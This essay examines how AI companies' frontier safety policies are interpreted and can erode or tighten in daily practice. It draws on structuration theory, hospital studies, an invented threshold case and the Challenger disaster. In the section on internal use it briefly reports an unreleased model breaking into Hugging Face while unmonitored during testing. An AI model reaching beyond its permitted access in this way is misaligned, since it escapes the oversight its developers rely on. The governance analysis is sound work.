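# How safety rules inside AI labs are reshaped by routine engineering practice

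## What AI companies' safety policies require and what can happen to them in use

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will judge whether its most capable ("frontier") models could help cause a catastrophe, and what it must do before it trains or releases one that could. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

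Much in these documents depends on how people interpret phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "significant change". Testers, engineers and managers have to decide what the phrases mean for a particular model, sometimes within days. Their decisions can preserve a rule's intended meaning, but they can also distort the rule, gradually weaken it or make it stricter.

### The parts of a framework

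The rules on biological weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, start from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to a disaster. In this case, a person with only basic scientific training uses the model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

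OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level of ability at which that path to harm becomes possible. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers use evaluations to check whether a model has reached that level. Some are automated proxy tests for the real danger, with a pass mark set in advance. Others are slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

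If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. It might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for, restrict who gets access, and guard the model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to copy it). Staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI then publishes a summary, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

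An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard. If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with such a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not get the protections ready in time. OpenAI's commitment has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical, the level above, also needs them during development, and OpenAI's written policy is to halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

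Of the twelve company safety policies METR examined, nine include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some of the actions it had previously committed to take when a model reached a threshold are now recommendations.

### One model, from training run to later updates

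OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and also covers incident response. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through all of them, and at each stage someone had to interpret a written rule.

**Training run.** During training, developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, each usually more capable than the last. OpenAI's framework covers this period only if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and staff then choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. An early checkpoint leaves more time to build safeguards, but it may lack abilities that appear later in training.

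**Internal use.** Companies use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High ability in cyberattack needs protection against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI gives no number for "large-scale". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses risks, from sabotage or from automated research, that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, which may be some time after staff begin using the model. Misjudging a model at this stage can have serious consequences. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while unmonitored during testing. OpenAI's chief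 scientist said this happened because the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

**Evaluation.** Under OpenAI's rules, test scores inform but do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far the testers trust their own tests. One good reason for this is that OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw the ability out.

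A harder question is who carries the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. One evaluator may reason that nobody has shown the model to be over the threshold, another that nobody has shown it to be under, and the threshold's wording allows both readings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, records that the company has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule that out. It did something similar with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September the company had run more tests, and *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

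In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a different threshold, a set level of ability in AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling this threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

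Before a launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose alternatives. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI's safety framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The group also commits to keeping its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and a launch team can cite this commitment if it thinks a request goes too far. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

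**Release.** On 3 September, two days after the Critical designation, OpenAI released the model and described its protections in its *Safety overview* (2026). The rules still open to interpretation at this point mostly concern disclosure. OpenAI may redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its report covers a sufficiently advanced model and is "significantly redacted", but its own officers, board or trustees judge whether the redactions are significant.

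**Later updates.** Companies keep changing models after release, and repeating every test after each change would be impractical. The Preparedness Framework therefore applies to incremental updates only where they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because a team may need to test an update to learn that it brought an unexpected increase. OpenAI's companion document partly addresses the problem with "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points such as the release of an updated model. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to revise the published report, and it can skip the revision if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

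A model comes back under the framework if there is a significant change in how people can use it and the old reports no longer fit. According to the change notes in Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. These agents might be such a change, or the existing reports might already cover them. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when the answer is unclear.

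### Who does the interpreting

Evaluators have the first say in how a safety policy is applied, since they choose the tests and decide how hard to push the model. Product teams can make new tests necessary by adding a feature or opening a model to a new group of users. Security staff decide who may access the model's weights and which alerts deserve a response.

The two companies differ in the levels above them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, the periodic document in which the company argues that its risks are justified. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that helps choose the directors. If the argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous,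 the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the company's framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. It is less clear who does the daily work under the group. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

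The same few people therefore often write a rule, interpret it and are accountable for the result. This isn't sinister in itself, since somebody has to settle ambiguities and insiders know the models best, but there may be nobody whose job is to object to a convenient interpretation.

### What the law adds

Until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond embarrassment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they do not, according to another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). The statute, published by Public.law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also requires developers to review their framework at least once a year. If they make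 a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They also have duties when they deploy a "substantially modified" model, and both quoted terms are open to interpretation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI says the Code requires it to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

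Both regimes let companies decide most of what their safety policies say, and a company can comply using a document other than its best-known policy. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. It covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with SB 53. It is therefore uncertain whether the law would require either company to justify a change made only to the Preparedness Framework or the RSP.

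### Reinterpretation, erosion and strengthening

Imagine a laboratory with the rule "we test every major new model for help with biological weapons before release".

Reinterpretation changes what a rule means in practice without changing its wording. For example, the laboratory trains an existing model further, and the staff agree, perhaps correctly, that the result is not a "major new" model and needs no tests.

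Erosion means that a rule protects less than it used to, on paper or in practice. Suppose the full tests take ten days but the launch is in six, so the team runs the half that fits. Nothing bad happens, and the schedule for the next launch allows only six days for testing from the start.

Engineers can also strengthen a safety rule without changing its text. For example, after a near miss, an engineer might change the release software so that no one can ship a model without a completed test record.

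It may take several launches to tell whether a reinterpretation is either of the other two, or neither. A rewritten rule is not by itself evidence of decline. In April 2025 OpenAI deleted the levels "low" and "medium" from its framework because, it said, they had played no part in operations. A reader comparing the two texts would see only that two levels were gone. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the protected model, a method it called flawed, and began testing each safeguard separately, which is arguably a stricter check.

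Other changes are harder to judge. In a 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, saying that rushing makes for poor testing. A sceptic could say that the company loosened a rule it had failed to meet. Both accounts fit the facts, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the later tests were more thorough and how far the models advanced in the longer gaps. The text of the policy contains neither fact.

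It also matters why work departs from a safety rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's difficulties into those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice fits badly with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies still fall short. Only a shortfall of the last kind is plainly a lapse. Where no one knows how to measure a danger well, people will have to improvise under any rule.

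### What evidence there is

The natural way to study this would be to sit in on meetings for a year. Sociologists have done so in other workplaces, but no one appears to have published such an ethnography of safety work inside a frontier AI company.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Social theory offers an account of how rules and daily habits shape each other, but it can't settle what happened at any one company. Studies of accidents show in detail how competent organisations came to accept warning signs, though investigators choose these cases because they ended badly. Fieldwork in other industries also covers ordinary days, but applies to AI labs only by analogy. Interviews with AI practitioners are more directly relevant, but limited to what people are willing to report about their own work. Successive versions of a policy show exactly how the wording changed and almost nothing about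 what staff did. Incident reports, accounts from present and former staff, and outside reviews are the sources closest to the labs. However, companies write most of the incident reports themselves, staff who speak out have seen only their own part of the company, and reviewers depend on the company for access.

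## How rules and everyday work shape each other: structuration theory

Structuration theory is an attempt to explain how social rules can guide people's behaviour when the rules exist only because people keep acting on them. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens set it out most fully in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He wanted to end a long dispute in sociology. Some sociologists treated society as something external to individuals and explained behaviour by the constraints it imposes. Others began with individuals and the meanings they attach to their actions, and said little about constraint. Giddens thought both groups were studying the wrong thing. He proposed studying practices, which are the things people do repeatedly in recognisably the same way.

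Structuration theory is useful here mostly as a guide to what lies between the assumption that staff do what an AI company's safety policy requires and the assumption that they do as they please regardless of it. Someone reading the policy can easily repeat either camp's mistake by making one of these assumptions.

### What counts as a rule

Giddens defines structure as rules and resources. He uses "rule" in an unusual sense, to mean a technique that people apply, mostly without reciting it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and a second person works out the formula, n² + n − 1. Someone could recite the formula without understanding it, or continue the series without being able to state the formula. Understanding the rule means being able to continue the series correctly.

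Written rules are then a special case, which Giddens calls "codified interpretations of rules rather than rules as such". His examples are laws, bureaucratic regulations and the rules of games. Writing a rule down may change how people apply it, but the wording alone can't settle how it applies, because a determined reader can make almost any action fit some reading of it. In the imaginary laboratory that tests every "major new model", the working rule is whatever staff know how to do when they have to decide whether a model is "major".

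Resources come in two kinds. Allocative resources are command over things, such as computing time, money and test equipment. Authoritative resources are command over people, such as the right to set a launch date or assign staff. Giddens insists that rules cannot be understood apart from resources, because a rule that nobody has the means to carry out does not organise anything.

The theory's central claim, which Giddens calls the duality of structure, is that structure is "both medium and outcome" of the practices it organises. His clearest example is language. A person who speaks correct English relies on the rules of English to make a point and also helps to keep those rules going, usually without meaning to. Similarly, an evaluator who decides that a retrained model is not "major" relies on her colleagues' current understanding of the word and makes that understanding a little firmer,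 even if she only meant to finish the review.

Small acts like hers can add up to results nobody wanted. Giddens illustrates this with two kinds of coins scattered on a chessboard. Someone moves each coin until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. This is a fairly mild preference, but the board ends up sharply segregated.

### What people know but do not say

Giddens distinguishes discursive consciousness, what people can put into words about their actions, from practical consciousness, what they simply know how to do. Most social knowledge is practical. For example, a good evaluator may sense that a test run "looks off" long before she can explain why. Knowledge can also move between the two, so a team may debate a question, settle it, and a year later follow the answer without remembering the debate.

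Interviews and published policies therefore miss much of this practical knowledge. Giddens also suspected that seemingly trivial procedures shape conduct more than abstract laws do. If he was right, the default settings in a testing script might affect a lab's behaviour more than its definition of catastrophe does.

Giddens argues that habits do not fully determine what people do. A person counts as an agent only if they could have acted differently, even if every alternative was unpleasant. Subordinates also have some power over their superiors, which Giddens calls the dialectic of control. A chief executive can overrule a junior evaluator, but may depend on her for the only reliable account of how the test went.

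In structuration theory, three links connect structure and action. *Giddens à la Carte* (Den Hond, Boersma and colleagues, 2012), a review of how management researchers have used the theory, describes how each link joins something people do on a particular occasion to something that lasts beyond it.

| Link | What people do through it | What they keep in being | How it might come up in a safety review |
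|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive schemes | Communicate | Shared meanings | Does this result count as a pass? |
| Norms | Approve, criticise and punish | Ideas of what is legitimate | Who has to justify themselves, the person who delays or the person who proceeds? |
| Control over resources | Exercise power | Relations of command | Who can pay for another test, and who sets the date? |

The separation is only for analysis. In a meeting, a remark such as "we've never counted that as a fail" both interprets a result and warns a colleague against calling it a fail.

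### The same scanner in two hospitals

The theory is very abstract, and other researchers had to turn it into something they could observe. The best-known attempt is a 1986 study by the sociologist Stephen Barley, who followed two Massachusetts hospitals as they introduced CT scanners, machines that build cross-sectional images of the body. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) describe his fieldwork in detail in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*. Barley shadowed the radiologists, who interpret the images, and the technologists, who run the machines. He began before the scanners were in use and continued for nearly nine months afterwards. He then reduced their exchanges to "scripts", recurring patterns of who asks, tells, corrects or defers to whom, and looked for when the scripts changed.

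At the hospital he called Suburban, the unit opened with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, plus two technologists who didn't. The technologists explained their choices without being asked, and the radiologist stated his preferences and often gave reasons. Within three weeks they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through. The technologists had to teach their superiors discreetly, and sometimes interpreted scans for them. The radiologists, embarrassed and anxious, blamed technologists for faults in the machine. Eventually they retreated to their office, and the technologists made most routine decisions on their own.

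The other hospital, Urban, started with two knowledgeable radiologists and eight technologists trained on other equipment. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own orders and took over the controls. Because the orders seemed arbitrary, the technologists kept asking for more of them. The radiologists concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn and took more control. The radiologists tried staying out of the scanning area to encourage independence, but the technologists came to their office with questions, which they answered sarcastically. After about two weeks, the radiologists were back at the machine. Things improved only when managers transferred out the four technologists whom the radiologists thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT, who were more willing to ask for help. Even then, radiologists kept more control than at Suburban.

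Urban's cycle is an observable example of the duality of structure. Neither group wanted the technologists to be dependent, but both made them so by responding sensibly to each other. The arrival of inexperienced doctors also pushed Suburban's two groups apart while bringing Urban's closer together, which would be hard to explain with a theory based only on the machine or only on job titles.

This famous comparison is imperfect, because it covers only two hospitals and, although they had the same technology, their mixtures of experience differed from the first day. To explain that difference, Black and colleagues built a mathematical simulation from Barley's data. They found that a hospital gets the benefits of a new machine soonest when doctors and technologists have comparable expertise in operating it. An analogous question for an AI company is whether its evaluators know as much about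 a new model as the engineers who trained it. If they know much less, they may end up like Urban's technologists, asking the engineers they are supposed to check what to do next.

### Software, routines and hospital wards

Software and policies are easier to alter than Barley's scanners, which were fixed pieces of equipment, and researchers disagreed about where their rules reside. One school, founded by Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole, held that designers build social rules into a technology and users then take them up. DeSanctis and Poole also wrote of a technology's "spirit", which Talking About Organizations' *Structuration Theory* describes as the general intent or values behind its features. People could use the technology in ways that were faithful or unfaithful to what the designers had built in.

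Orlikowski had once held a similar view but argued against it in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000). She reasoned that a voting procedure in meeting software does not structure anything until people routinely vote with it. Before that, it is at best a "potential" element of structure and at worst clutter on a hard drive. She said the same of corporate policies. Her "practice lens" therefore starts from what people repeatedly do with their tools, including the features they ignore and the workarounds they invent. She observed that most people use at most a quarter of what their office software can do.

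This view is a good corrective in studying safety rules because it directs attention to the form that staff actually fill in rather than the better form that nobody opens. But if a rule is only what practice has made of it, practice can never violate it, and no one can say that the rule has eroded. Judging erosion requires a fixed standard outside current practice, such as the rule's original wording or stated purpose. DeSanctis and Poole's distinction between faithful and unfaithful use has its difficulties, but it at least retains such a standard.

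Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, offered a more workable vocabulary. The ostensive aspect of a routine is the general idea of it, as people would describe it, such as "we run the full set of biology tests before release". The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. On one Tuesday, for instance, two engineers might run the tests but skip one because a server is down. People use the general idea to guide, justify and criticise particular performances, and enough altered performances will change that idea.

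The argument drew on fieldwork that Feldman (2000) reported in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*. She studied hiring, budgeting, the annual closing of the residence halls and other routines in the housing department of a large American state university. Even these mundane routines kept changing, because the staff responded to how the last round had gone. So a routine can change a lot without anyone being careless or rebellious. A safety test that staff repeat for every model would presumably be no more stable.

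Groves, Meisenbach and Scott-Cawiezell (2011) applied the theory to safety in nursing in *Keeping patients safe in healthcare organizations*, a theoretical paper based on published literature. They proposed that a hospital's safety culture is a system that nurses reproduce whenever they talk about safety and act on it, and that this system in turn limits and enables what nurses can do. They also warned that a hospital contains several value systems at once, and that safety competes with the others.

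In *Nurse leader agency*, Sahay, Willis and colleagues (2022) give some idea of how this might work on a ward. They interviewed 24 nurse leaders in Australia about how they supported new graduates. One described telling a hesitant graduate that he or she had every right to call the doctor. The graduate already had that right but lacked confidence that using it would be acceptable, and a senior colleague could supply that confidence in a sentence. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' accounts may differ from what they did. They also searched the interviews for passages that illustrated Giddens's concepts, a method that will usually find some and can't show that the concepts are wrong.

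The review *Effectiveness of Nursing Documentation Frameworks (SBAR, SOAP, and PIE)* summarises a later experiment by Groves and colleagues. They randomly divided 20 nurses into two groups and, in a simulated handover between shifts, gave one group explicit safety cues such as "high risk for falls". The nurses who heard the cues completed 60.5% of the relevant safety actions, and the others completed 57.9%. With ten nurses in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The cues had less effect on highly routine behaviour, as one might expect if such behaviour depends more on practical know-how than on words. But a large effect would also have fitted the theory, which holds that talk reproduces safety culture.

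### An invented case: a model scores 48%

This invented case shows the three links in a single decision. A company's policy requires extra safeguards before release if a model scores 50% or higher on a test of cyberattack skills. A new model solves 288 of the test's 600 problems, or 48%, and the evaluators report a margin of error of 4 points either way. The launch is in nine days, but the safeguards, a set of filters and a scheme for restricting access, would take three weeks to prepare.

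Three people can give the same sentence in a policy different meanings. The launch manager compares the score of 48% with the threshold of 50% and concludes that the model is below the line. The evaluator who ran the test sees a range from 44% to 52% and a policy intended to prevent harm, so she thinks the model should count as over the line unless the whole range falls below it. A statistician on the team, used to scientific papers, would say the test hasn't shown that the model is over the line until the whole range lies above 50%. In practice, the evaluator's reading puts the threshold at a score of about 46%, the manager's at 50% and the statistician's at about 54%.

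The numbers don't determine which of them to choose. With no other information, the team would put the chance that the model's true success rate exceeds 50% at roughly one in six. Whether that chance is small enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. "Passes" is also less precise than it seemed, because the model had only one attempt at each problem. It would solve more of them with ten attempts, and a patient attacker might try that many times.

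**Norms.** An unwritten rule at this company requires evidence from people who want to delay a launch, but not from people who want to keep to the schedule. The evaluator also remembers a colleague who held up a release over a result that turned out to be a software bug, and who was reminded of it for months. She could still object, but that would use up credibility she may want for a more serious case. She would find the same objection much easier to make if a senior manager had publicly thanked that colleague for stopping the release.

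**Resources.** Measuring better, the obvious solution, requires more problems or more computing time. Halving the margin of error would take 2,400 problems, four times the 600 the company has, and contractors would need about a month to write more. A ten-attempt version would need computing time that the training team has already booked. The head of safety has the authority to delay the launch but has already used it once this quarter. The evaluator's own resource is her signature on the report, which the launch manager needs.

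As a compromise, they agree that the company will count the single figure of 48%, release the model on schedule and run a harder version of the test within a month. The evaluator signs, and in her report she writes "48%, below threshold", followed by a paragraph on uncertainty.

The result might have been different if the filters had already been available from an earlier model. The cautious reading would then have been easy to follow, and the launch manager would probably have accepted it without much discussion. Everyone would have remembered this as a decision about what "passes" means, although the availability of the filters had settled it.

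Four months later, the next model scores 49.5% with the same margin of error. A new evaluator, who was not at the earlier meeting, copies the old report and changes the numbers. Meanwhile, an engineer has added a line to the testing software that displays a green light if the score is below 50%. The harder test never took place because the contractors' budget went to something more urgent. To take account of the margin of error, the new evaluator would have to argue against a green light and explain why this model deserves stricter treatment than the last one. Nobody raises the margin of error when the third model is tested.

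The first team debated how to interpret the policy, while the third team only knows how to fill in the report. No one has amended the policy, so an outsider comparing its versions would find no change. If the first team had chosen the cautious interpretation, the engineer might have programmed the light to turn red at 46%, and the same process would have preserved a stricter rule. OpenAI's cautious reading of its inconclusive cybersecurity tests on Astra could likewise set a precedent for staff who handle similar cases later.

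Precedents like these can be reversed. The new evaluator could ask what happened to the harder test, perhaps prompted by a break-in somewhere. If the staff had at first treated 48% as a warning sign by their own standards, their later comfort with it would be normalization of deviance. The evidence for that concept comes mainly from studies of accidents.

### Objections to the theory

The British sociologist Margaret Archer has argued since 1982 that Giddens fuses structure and action, which researchers need to keep apart. She called this fusing "central conflation". If structure exists only in action, and action always draws on structure, it is hard to study how either affects the other. Her alternative puts the two in sequence. People inherit conditions they did not make, act within them, and leave changed conditions for whoever comes next. In the invented case, somebody chose the figure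 of 50% before the evaluator joined the company. Her reading it did not bring it into existence, and it will limit her whether or not she agrees with it.

Den Hond and colleagues agree with those who consider the charge misplaced. They note that rules also persist between the occasions when people use them, in memory and in what Giddens called symbolic tokens, such as money. Researchers can therefore separate structure from action when they need to. This seems right as a matter of method, although it means accepting much of Archer's argument. Anyone studying a safety rule has to record what staff took it to mean before a decision and again afterwards. Barley's fieldwork was convincing largely because he did something similar and could date each change to within weeks.

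A more practical problem is that the theory makes weak predictions. It would fit a 48% result that led to a release, a delay or a compromise. Den Hond and colleagues found 253 empirical papers in management and organisation studies that cited Giddens's main books on the theory or used its name. Of these, 188 mentioned him only in passing, 50 applied one or two of the three concepts the reviewers considered central, and 15 applied all three. Nicky Gregson, a critic they discuss, had concluded in 1989 that the theory was irrelevant to empirical work, though Giddens never claimed to be supplying a research method.

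Den Hond and colleagues reply that researchers can use structuration as one building block in explanations of change and add more specific theories to it. For example, Black and colleagues complained that the duality of structure gives theorists "little guidance", but their simulation produced a claim about balanced expertise that someone could test in a third hospital. They reached that prediction by adding ideas about knowledge and how people accumulate it to Giddens's suggestion that the influence would run both ways.

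Giddens's treatment of documents and software is unclear, which matters for safety policies. Orlikowski noted that his theory contains no explicit account of technology. Hauptmann (2015), in *Reconsidering the 'Practice Lens'*, draws on the German sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer to argue that the focus on habit also understates the importance of written rules. Unlike habits, which come from the past, written rules let people plan, because they can work out in advance what will follow if they obey or break them. Written rules are therefore a resource for the people subject to them as well as for those who wrote them. In the invented case, an evaluator can use a written policy to make an argument that she could not make from a hunch.

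Hauptmann adds that rule makers can delegate a rule to people, who have to interpret it, or to machines, which carry it out mechanically. The green light in the testing software is a rule delegated to a machine. Once the engineer has written it, it applies the same rule at every launch, whatever the staff have come to believe about margins of error. An advocate of the practice lens could point out that the light has no effect unless people heed it, and that somebody can always change the code. But changing code takes effort and usually leaves a record, whereas a shared understanding can change without either.

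Hauptmann repeats Wittgenstein's example of a signpost, which helps only travellers who already know to follow the direction it points. He also notes that rule makers leave out whatever they expect people to do anyway, which is why most roads have no minimum speed limit. Safety policies presumably have similar gaps. The people who wrote them had certain colleagues in mind and may not have written down what those colleagues took for granted. When those colleagues leave, any unwritten part of the rule is lost, even though the text stays the same.

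### Two rival accounts

Sociologists have at least two other explanations for a gap between a written rule and daily work. One is decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, customers and professions expect them, and because doing so brings legitimacy and money. These structures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two separate, avoid close inspection and rely on a show of confidence that everyone is doing their job. Schools, for example, can count enrolled pupils and qualified teachers without looking closely at how much anyone learns.

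If an AI company had decoupled its safety policy from daily work, the policy would change when outsiders changed their demands, while the work would carry on much as before. In the invented case, the launch date would stay the same whether the model scored 48% or 58%, and the argument about margins would be for show or would not happen. The best evidence against decoupling would be a bad score that had delayed a launch or forced expensive safeguards, preferably when no outsider was watching. Comparing successive versions of published policies is a partial test because it shows whether the wording follows outside pressure.

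Theories of organisational learning start instead from feedback. In an influential 1988 review, Barbara Levitt and James March described organisations as drawing lessons from experience and storing them in routines. On this account, a company reinterprets its 50% rule in response to experience. It might begin to count the top of the range, for example, after a model that scored 48% turned out to be much more capable in the hands of real attackers. Teams that receive the same feedback should come to similar conclusions, and a rule should stay roughly the same if no new information about it arrives.

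Levitt and March recognised that the lessons could be wrong, because organisations can learn superstitiously when they misjudge which of their actions caused a success. This is a serious danger when disasters are rare. Unnecessary delays irritate everyone at every launch, but a catastrophe that a delay prevented leaves no trace. Even a company that learned diligently from experience might well conclude after each launch that its safety margins were too wide.

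Structuration theory predicts patterns that neither rival theory does. The working meaning of a rule may shift because a key person left, a budget moved or an engineer automated a comparison, even if no outsider has demanded anything and no new evidence about the danger has arrived. Two teams in the same company, with the same policy and information, may settle on different readings and keep them, as the two hospitals did with their scanners. People who defend a reading will tend to cite how colleagues handled the last case rather than the purpose of the rule.

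All three accounts can be true of one company. It might decouple a rule adopted to please a regulator from its daily work, learn quickly about cyberattacks because attackers supply constant feedback, and gradually come to interpret its biology threshold in a way nobody chose. To tell which account explains a given change, researchers would need the reasons staff gave at the time, since later explanations tend to make any decision look like a lesson learned.

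A company could run part of the test with little effort by giving several of its evaluation teams the same anonymous 48% result, asking each for a ruling and a reason, and then checking how the teams had ruled on real models. If the teams ruled differently, each following its own past cases, that would support structuration. If they agreed and cited the same incident, learning would be the better explanation. If they agreed that such a model needed safeguards, but the company had been releasing similar models without them, that would suggest decoupling.

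## Normalization of deviance, from Challenger to other industries

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept as normal something it once considered a warning under its own standards. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Researchers have since applied the idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and, most recently, AI companies. Some of these applications are much better supported than others, partly because many people who use the term misunderstand what Vaughan found.

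### What Vaughan found at NASA

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. On Challenger's last flight, hot gas got past the rings in one joint and destroyed the shuttle. The night before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had warned NASA on a conference call that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. NASA had known for years that rings were coming back from flights damaged. After a presidential commission made this public, most people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

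Vaughan believed this too when she began. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts that in the thirteenth month of her research she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's written procedures and found that staff had followed the procedures each time. For example, members of the commission were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters. But at NASA, such a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception.

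She then used more than 122,000 pages of NASA's archived documents to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage to the rings after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that it was safe to fly, and formally classified the damage as an "acceptable risk". The first such decision set a numerical standard for how much damage they would tolerate. When the next shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. They had seen erosion on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, including nine of the last ten, according to Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

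The deviance was therefore mostly in the hardware. The original design goal was that no joint would fail, and the rings were performing worse than the engineers had once expected. People came to see more damage as normal.

Vaughan named three causes and thought none would have been enough alone. In the first, which she called the production of culture, the managers and engineers who worked on the boosters gradually came to share the belief, with each new precedent, that the risk was acceptable.

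The second was what she called the culture of production. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of success. Engineers had already learned in their training to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, so nobody had to order them to cut corners. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on faulty parachutes than on eroded O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive and the eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

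Her third cause was structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines unintentionally keep people from seeing the whole problem. Everyone involved knew about the damage, but the organisation's structure obscured how serious it was. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. NASA's outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

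On Vaughan's account, NASA's staff would probably have passed an audit of whether they followed the rules, so stricter enforcement is not an obvious remedy. Popular summaries tend to describe misconduct instead. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book from a US health agency, blames "a tendency toward secrecy within silos". The programmer Simon Willison describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols" in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025).

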